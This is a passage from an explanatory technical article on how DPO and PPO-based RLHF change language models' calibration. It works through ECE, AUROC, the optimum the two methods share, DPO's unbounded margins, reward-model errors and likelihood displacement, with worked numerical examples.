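# How direct preference optimization and PPO-based RLHF affect the calibration of language models

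## Calibration, confidence and the two ways of training on preferences

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. People can read these probabilities as the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives multiple-choice options a probability of 0.8, about 80% of those options turn out to be correct.

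After pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents, language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Calibration tends to get worse when developers then train them on human judgments of which answers are better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) first made this loss widely known, with two plots of the same model before and after post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already described preference-trained models as looking very miscalibrated. It reported that dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution, largely fixed the problem.

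Developers have two main ways to train on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate model that scores answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on human judgments. Developers rarely publish how either method affects calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. The evidence therefore comes largely from academic experiments on open models.

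### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The standard definition of calibration comes from work on image and text classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, its predictions at that level are right with probability $p$, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right.

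Researchers can't check calibration at every value of $p$ with a finite number of answers, so they sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its confidence implied.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

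$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of answers in the bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The best possible ECE is 0, which means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

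Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 24 of them are right. After further training, the same 66 answers are right, but the model's confidence in every answer is 0.95.

| | Answers | Right | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first bin | 60 | 42 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
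| Before, second bin | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After, single bin | 100 | 66 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.29 although the model knows exactly as much as before.

When a model is overconfident in every bin, or at best level with its accuracy, each term inside the absolute value has the same sign. The bins then add up to something simpler:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

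In the example, mean confidence before the extra training is 0.78, accuracy is 0.66, and ECE is the difference, 0.12. Preference-trained models are often overconfident at nearly every confidence level, so the identity is a good approximation for them. ECE can therefore fall while a model becomes more confident, provided that accuracy rises faster. If accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and mean confidence from 0.78 to 0.88, ECE would drop from 0.12 to 0.08. This makes ECE hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, saw ECE fall after both reinforcement learning and DPO, and attributed the improvement to higher accuracy rather than better confidence.

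ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. If a model gives most answers a confidence near 1, equal-width bins put almost all of them into the top bin, where overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. The result also depends on which probabilities are binned. The usual version counts only the probability of the option the model chose. The GPT-4 plots count the probabilities of all four options for each question, so a very confident model contributes many points near zero, where it is mostly right. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) computed both kinds of ECE for one DPO-trained Llama model on the same questions and got 0.195 for the chosen option and 0.095 averaged over the options.

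A model can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model that assigns 0.25 to each of four options on every question, and is right a quarter of the time, has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help users decide which answers to trust.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that missing property. It is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example before the extra training, there are 66 × 34 = 2,244 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 672 of these pairs and ties in 1,140, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. Once every answer has a confidence of 0.95, all pairs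 tie and AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If training had moved the 0.9 answers to 0.99 and the 0.6 answers to 0.95, AUROC would have stayed at 0.55 while ECE rose to 0.31. Such damage is comparatively mild, because someone with a set of labelled answers can map the inflated numbers back to sensible ones. A fall in AUROC is worse, because it means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, and no order-preserving rescaling can restore that separation.

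### Three readings of confidence

Every one of these measures needs a confidence score for each answer, and researchers obtain it in several ways. The most direct is token-probability confidence. For a question with options A to D, Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of one letter by the total probability of the four letters:

$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{j'\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(j'\mid x)}$$

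The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the language model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for the question with its options, and $j$ for the letter being scored. Dividing by the letters' total probability matters because a chat model may put much of its probability on other openings, such as "Certainly". If the model assigns the letters 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and 0.60 to everything else, its raw confidence in A is 0.30 and its normalized confidence is 0.75. Xie and colleagues compared the two measures on seven tasks. Normalizing raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B from 0.538 to 0.748, but that of GLM-4-9B only from 0.791 to 0.792. Without normalization, a model's confidence can therefore appear nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

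Free-form answers have no short list of options over which to normalize. Researchers can multiply an answer's token probabilities, often with a correction for length, but a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Xie and colleagues therefore let the model answer first and then ask it whether the answer is correct, Yes or No. Confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They take these probabilities from the twenty most likely first tokens and count anything outside the twenty as zero, so confidence is exactly 1 when only "Yes" is among them.

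This second reading concerns a judgment about an answer, and the judgment can depend on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, which leaves open whether the models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow that format.

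Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is a score the model writes when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". It works for almost any task, needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, and is what users see. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it varies with the wording of the prompt and does not separate whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty from whether it puts that information into words accurately.

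One training method can move these readings by different amounts, or in opposite directions, because the letter "B", "Yes" after a finished answer and the digits of "90%" are different tokens predicted in different contexts. If people preferred answers that sounded sure, training could teach a model to write "90%" after every answer while its probabilities over the options stayed informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that either of these two readings can be well calibrated while the other is poor. A result about "confidence" after DPO or PPO therefore applies only to the reading that was measured.

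### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model on example answers. As in pretraining, the model learns to give high probability to the text it is trained on.

Next, the developers have the SFT model write two responses to each of many prompts and ask people which one they prefer. The preferred response is the chosen one, $y_w$, and the other the rejected one, $y_l$. A reward model $r$ learns to assign each response a number that accounts for these choices. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

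$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as a response to the prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, while a reward for $y_w$ that is higher by 1 gives 73%, and one higher by 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

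In the last step the language model trains against the reward model, with the objective

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift as the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty is the part of RLHF that most directly limits the model's confidence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

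PPO works towards this objective in small rounds. The current model writes responses and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and the "advantage" is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, clipping the change to limit how far each update moves the model. The updated model then writes new responses for the next round. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later variant of PPO, drops the value function and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

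### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the same SFT model and can use the same preference pairs. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the contrast, RLHF uses the preference data to fit a reward model, which then helps to train both the language model and the value function, whereas DPO trains the language model on the data directly. Rafailov and colleagues arrived at the method by rewriting the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities and placing the result in the Bradley-Terry formula. The rewritten reward, called the implicit reward, scores a response by how far training has changed its probability:

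$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. $\beta$ plays the part that it has in the RLHF objective. Training then minimizes the loss

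$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\bigl(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, so the loss is an average over them. $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The expression in brackets is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss falls as this difference grows.

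At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the formula gives the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the difference inside the brackets becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the formula gives 53%.

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the model during training. In theory, it has the same optimum as KL-penalized RLHF. IPO, KTO and SimPO are later offline methods that also train on fixed data but use different losses.

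The practical difference between DPO and on-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO is that DPO does not sample from the model during training. It is an offline method, so its responses are written before training starts and stay the same as the model changes. In the original recipe they come from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expect developers to reuse public preference sets, whose responses another model may have written. Where the SFT model behind a public set is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. PPO and GRPO train on what the current model has just written, so an answer that the model starts to overuse is scored repeatedly. Xiao and colleagues mention earlier findings that on-policy training reduces the mismatch between training data and the model's own responses, but those findings concern performance and do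 not establish how on-policy training affects confidence.

### One starting model, two methods

The question is then which method moves confidence further from accuracy when both start from the same model. The starting model matters because a model's final ECE depends partly on its ECE before training. Suppose PPO raises one model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.15, while DPO raises another's from 0.03 to 0.12. The DPO model ends with the better ECE, even though DPO increased ECE nine times as much as PPO did.

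*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version is significantly miscalibrated, and the other two are better calibrated. Since the DPO model was trained from the SFT model, the difference between them reflects the DPO stage. The lineage has no PPO branch, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning from the same SFT model would have harmed calibration more or less than DPO did.

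Adding that branch changes several things at once. PPO has a different loss from DPO, trains on different responses and relies on a reward model that can make errors. Many GRPO runs also replace human preferences with an automatic check of whether the answer is correct, which is information that preference pairs do not contain. A gap in calibration between a DPO model and a GRPO model could come from any of these differences, and only an experiment that varies them separately can show which.

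## What the training objectives imply about confidence

PPO and DPO train models differently, but in theory both have the same optimal model. If both reached it, calibration would not depend on the choice of method. The algebra behind this result also shows how confident that model would be and where real training runs are likely to depart from it.

### The optimum that RLHF and DPO share

For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective written out over all possible responses is

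$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The products in the denominator do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution:

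$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Training to this optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a response with reward $r_1$ against one with reward $r_2$ by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$.

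Rafailov and colleagues took this solution from earlier work and built DPO by solving it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, leaving the DPO loss. Minimizing this loss amounts to fitting a reward model whose rewards are written in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards written this way can express any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model.

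*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal model when human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof assumes that both methods use the same reference model and the same $\beta$, that the true preference probabilities are known rather than estimated from a finite set of labels, that the model can represent any distribution, and that the optimizer finds the best one. Two models that meet these conditions give the same probability to every token, so any measure of confidence gives the same result for both. If a DPO model and an RLHF model differ in calibration, at least one condition must have failed, for example because of too few labels, errors in the reward model, training that stopped too early, or a different $\beta$.

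### Why the shared optimum can be overconfident

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and 60% of judges prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry reward difference that matches this split is log 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum, the odds of the first response over the second are therefore $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the model's split between the two responses is 60 to 40, the same as the judges'. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the split becomes 98 to 2.

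| Judges who prefer the response | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

In these examples, the model favours the majority's choice by a larger margin than the judges do, even though the reward is exact and training has fully succeeded. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call extreme cases, where minority preferences all but disappear, "preference collapse". They note that $\beta=0.1$ is enough to produce one.

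Their main argument, however, concerns the reference model. They take the judges' proportions as the target, which the optimum reproduces only when $\beta=1$ and the reference model is uniform over the responses. No real language model is uniform in this way. If the reference model favours the first of two responses by 90 to 10 and the judges favour it by 60 to 40, the optimum at $\beta=1$ favours it by 93 to 7. If the judges instead prefer the second response by 60 to 40, the optimum still favours the first by 86 to 14. A smaller $\beta$ lets the judges' preference override the reference model's, but it also exaggerates their majority.

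Reference models that strongly favor one response over another appear to be common. When Xiao, Li and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in response length are responsible, but say the exact cause is unclear. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token response is 1,024 times as likely as a 30-token one. They think stopping training early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because the training target itself is biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure in the same family does not help either.

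They then replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, and trained both versions with PPO. The mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model with the usual penalty had barely moved from its reference model, which suggests that it inherited most of its mismatch from the reference. Although the Llama model matched the reward model better with the new term, its responses were less varied, with an entropy of 0.79 against 1.05. The experiment included no DPO models and did not check whether answers were right.

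### From preferences to correct answers

Matching the split in human judgments is a different goal from calibration. Xiao, Li and colleagues call for such matching only on questions without a single correct answer. For factual questions, Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception held by half of all people but should not assert it half the time. A model that gives one answer 98% probability where judges split 60 to 40 is well calibrated if the answers it favours this strongly are right 98% of the time.

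The link to calibration therefore needs a further step, which Xiao, Hou and colleagues supply in their later work on restoring calibration. They argue that a model trained with either RLHF or DPO to concentrate probability on one response of a pair will also concentrate it on one letter in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that letter is right. This is a claim about how networks generalize. It does not follow from the formula for the optimum, which does not determine how the model answers questions that the preference data never covered.

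When the reward applies to the options, its effect on confidence is easy to calculate. Suppose the reference model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reward is 1 for the first option and 0 for the others. At $\beta=1$, training multiplies the first probability by $e$, about 2.72, before rescaling all four to sum to 1, so the model's confidence in that option rises to 1.36/1.86, or 0.73.

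| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option (reward 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |
| Second option | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |
| Third option | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| Fourth option | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

If the reference model is well calibrated, the first option is right on 50 of 100 questions like this one. If that option is rewarded for something unrelated to correctness, such as its tone, training raises confidence in it from 0.5 to 0.73, but it is still right on only 50. ECE therefore rises from 0 to 0.23, or to 0.38 at $\beta=0.5$.

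The rise in confidence can also be justified. The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference probability as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence. A confidence of 0.73 is correct if the first option gets the reward 2.72 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. At $\beta=0.5$ that ratio would have to be 7.39. If the right option always got the reward, even $\beta=0.1$ would not cause overconfidence, because the model would give the right option a probability above 0.999 and answer every question correctly. The optimum is overconfident when $e^{r/\beta}$ overstates how strongly the reward indicates correctness. This is a real danger with human preferences, because judges can prefer an answer for many reasons besides its accuracy, and developers do not choose $\beta$ to match the strength of that evidence.

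### Why DPO might overfit more than PPO

All of this applies equally to RLHF and DPO, but Azar and colleagues give a reason to expect DPO to do worse in practice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference probability $p$ corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper limit. The difference is 1.4 for a preference of 80%, 4.6 for 99%, and infinite for a unanimous preference.

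Preference datasets make people look unanimous about most pairs of responses. If 80% of people would prefer the first response but only one person has labelled the pair, the observed preference is either 100% or 0%. With three labels, there is still a 51% chance that all of them favour the first response. Azar and colleagues expect this to be a substantial problem for language models, because there are so many possible prompts and responses that few labels cover any one of them.

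For a pair with one label, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

| Margin $m$ | Predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred | Loss | Weight of the pair in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
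| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

When a pair of responses has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. If 100 people had labelled the pair and 60 had chosen the first response, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log 1.5, because the loss from the 40 opposing labels would rise with the margin. Changing $\beta$ does not make the best margin finite, because it only sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. At any value of $\beta$, the optimum for the observed data gives the rejected response a probability of zero, and the KL penalty then has no effect.

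A reward model trained on the same labels uses the same loss and has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues accept that both RLHF and DPO can overfit in principle, but observe that reward models in practice stay underfitted, partly because developers regularize them, and so assign finite rewards even to pairs that look unanimous. PPO then balances a finite reward against the KL penalty, so the penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the conclusion that DPO may learn policies that are under-regularized and that converge to deterministic actions, which for a language model means always giving the same response.

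Azar and colleagues' argument is about regularization in general. They support it with proofs and simple examples that have only a few actions, and they don't measure the calibration of a language model. They propose a different offline loss, IPO, which prevents the margin from growing without limit. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to overfitting in both RLHF pipelines and DPO. The weakness begins with the Bradley-Terry formula that both methods use.

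The contrast between finite and infinite is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose an underfitted reward model gives the chosen response an advantage of 2 over the rejected one. At $\beta=1$ the optimum multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 7, but at $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies them by nearly 500 million. The second factor is finite, but in practice it amounts to certainty. An underfitted reward model protects calibration only if its reward differences are small compared with $\beta$.

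A model can also be virtually certain which of two long responses it would write without being certain about any single token, including the letter of a multiple-choice answer. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, a DPO margin of 5 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{50}$. If both responses have 200 tokens, the model can do this by raising the probability of each chosen token by 13% on average and lowering that of each rejected token by 12%.

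DPO has another gap in its regularization. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.02 and 0.01, although the second case leaves another 0.27 for responses outside the pair. With limited data, many different models can therefore reach the same loss, and their calibration may differ. PPO estimates its KL penalty on responses sampled from the current model, so it can still penalize a shift of probability to an unusual response.

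### Early stopping and errors in the reward model

An infinite optimal margin matters less if training stops while the margin is still moderate. Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can limit the overfitting. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's update by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, so updates shrink as the margin grows. If the margin grew at a rate proportional to this weight, reaching 10 would take about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. Real training won't match this ratio exactly, because pairs share parameters and common optimizers partly compensate for shrinking gradients, but a DPO run of ordinary length can still end with moderate margins.

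The two methods still differ when developers stop training early. Early stopping can produce the underfitted reward model in Azar and colleagues' argument. Xiao, Li and colleagues, for example, stopped their reward models early to prevent over-optimization. With PPO, developers can stop training the reward model before it becomes too extreme, then train the language model for as long as they like against fixed, finite rewards. They can also raise $\beta$ to compensate for inflated rewards, as Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest when they describe $\beta$ as a possible calibration parameter for the reward. In DPO, the language model and the implicit reward are the same network. Stopping early limits both, so the final confidence depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The unbounded-margin argument predicts more overconfidence from DPO if developers train it for a long time on pairs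 with one label each. It does not predict how large the difference will be after a short, carefully tuned run.

PPO, however, relies on a reward model that is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how training for high scores gradually leads the language model to write responses unlike the reward model's training data. The reward model overestimates some of these responses, and PPO reinforces the errors. In the paper's experiments, PPO performed relatively poorly for this reason, and DPO did better. The paper argues that DPO avoids this failure because it does not use a reward model to score newly generated responses, but acknowledges that DPO can overfit its training data instead.

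Those results concern the quality of responses, but the formula for the optimum shows how reward errors could affect confidence. If the reward model overestimates the reward for a wrong answer by 0.5, the error multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^5$, about 148, at $\beta=0.1$. A finite reward that favours a wrong answer can damage calibration more than an excessive margin in favour of a right one. Azar and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on the reward model being both underfitted and reasonably accurate on the responses PPO produces. Theory alone can't settle which failure is larger, because that depends on the data, the reward model, $\beta$ and the length of training.

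### Does training fit the frequency of answers?

Xie and colleagues instead draw the line between SFT and all preference training. They assume that a model becomes calibrated when its loss makes it match the frequencies in its training data. SFT minimizes the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model plus a constant. If a model can't distinguish 100 training questions, and the answer to 70 of them is B, the loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.7. That probability is also calibrated, provided the training answers are correct and the training questions are representative of those the model will later be given.

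PPO and GRPO do not fit these frequencies. As Xie and colleagues describe them, they raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage however often those tokens occur in any data. DPO does maximize a likelihood, but of the judges' choices rather than of the answers. In the 60-to-40 example with $\beta=0.1$, the DPO optimum gives the first response 58 times the probability of the second. Putting this ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula gives $\sigma(0.1\times\log 57.7)$, which is 60%, the same as the judges' rate. The model's implicit reward is therefore calibrated to human preferences, but the model writes the first response 98% of the time.

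The argument is less convincing about PPO. Xie and colleagues say that repeated updates amplify even slight advantages until the model is nearly certain. This is true of the PPO objective they analyze, which has no KL penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that maximizing reward alone puts all probability on a highest-reward response, even if only 51% of judges prefer it. With the penalty and a uniform reference policy, the same slight advantage gives that response a probability of 51% at $\beta=1$ and 60% at $\beta=0.1$. How far PPO sharpens a model therefore depends on the penalty and the size of the rewards.

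SFT does not guarantee calibration either. A network that can recognize each training question minimizes its loss by giving the recorded answer a probability of 1, which is the same single-label problem that Azar and colleagues identify in DPO. Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were overconfident even though they were trained with this kind of loss. A model learns useful frequencies from SFT only while it generalizes across similar questions instead of memorizing them.

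If every step of the argument held, PPO and DPO would both produce worse-calibrated models than SFT on representative answers, because neither fits the frequency of correct answers. The argument would still not show which of the two is worse, because it gives no measure of how far each departs from that frequency. The accompanying experiment compares DPO with GRPO and includes no PPO run.

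## Where probability goes during DPO and on-policy training

A common explanation of overconfidence after DPO is that training pushes probability towards the chosen responses until the model is almost certain of them. Xie and colleagues hold a version of this view. They conclude that the model has to become overconfident in the chosen responses to rank the pairs well, because the DPO loss controls only the relative probabilities of the two responses. In *CATTO*, Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) also argue that preference training leaves the absolute scale of probabilities unconstrained, and they add that it often drives the model's raw scores to extreme values. In a comparison they plot for a single random seed, ECE was 18.10% after SFT and 19.45% after DPO.

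DPO can widen the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses without making the chosen one more likely, because the gap also grows when both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. This happens in many DPO runs, so the extra confidence in those runs must come from something other than a rise in the chosen response's probability.

### The two pushes in the DPO gradient

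For each preference pair, gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\bigl(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\bigr)\Bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Bigr]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. The first term in the square brackets pushes the log probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes that of the rejected response down. The factor with $\sigma$ is the pair's weight, which is 0.5 when the implicit reward margin is zero and shrinks as the margin grows. $\beta$ scales the whole update.

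DPO's gradient always gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, but this doesn't guarantee that the chosen response will become more likely. The network uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely can do the same to a chosen response that resembles it.

### The chosen response often becomes less probable

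*Smaug*, *From r to Q\** and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (all 2024) reported that chosen and rejected responses both lose probability during DPO. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, cite all three and observed the same decline in their own runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this decline likelihood displacement and reproduced it in a setting as simple as one prompt with one-word answers.

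Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the words they wanted it to prefer, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with $\beta=0.1$. They repeated this for ten prompts and dropped any run in which the loss rose.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | spelling variants of "yes" |
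| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no", also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

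These numbers give the largest fall between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. Some of the shifts were temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" with a leading space, which count as separate tokens. Llama-3-8B stopped writing "Yes", but after 100 steps the probability of "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a leading space and by 0.26 without one. Its answer still agreed with the statement, but a confidence score based only on the token "Yes" would have collapsed.

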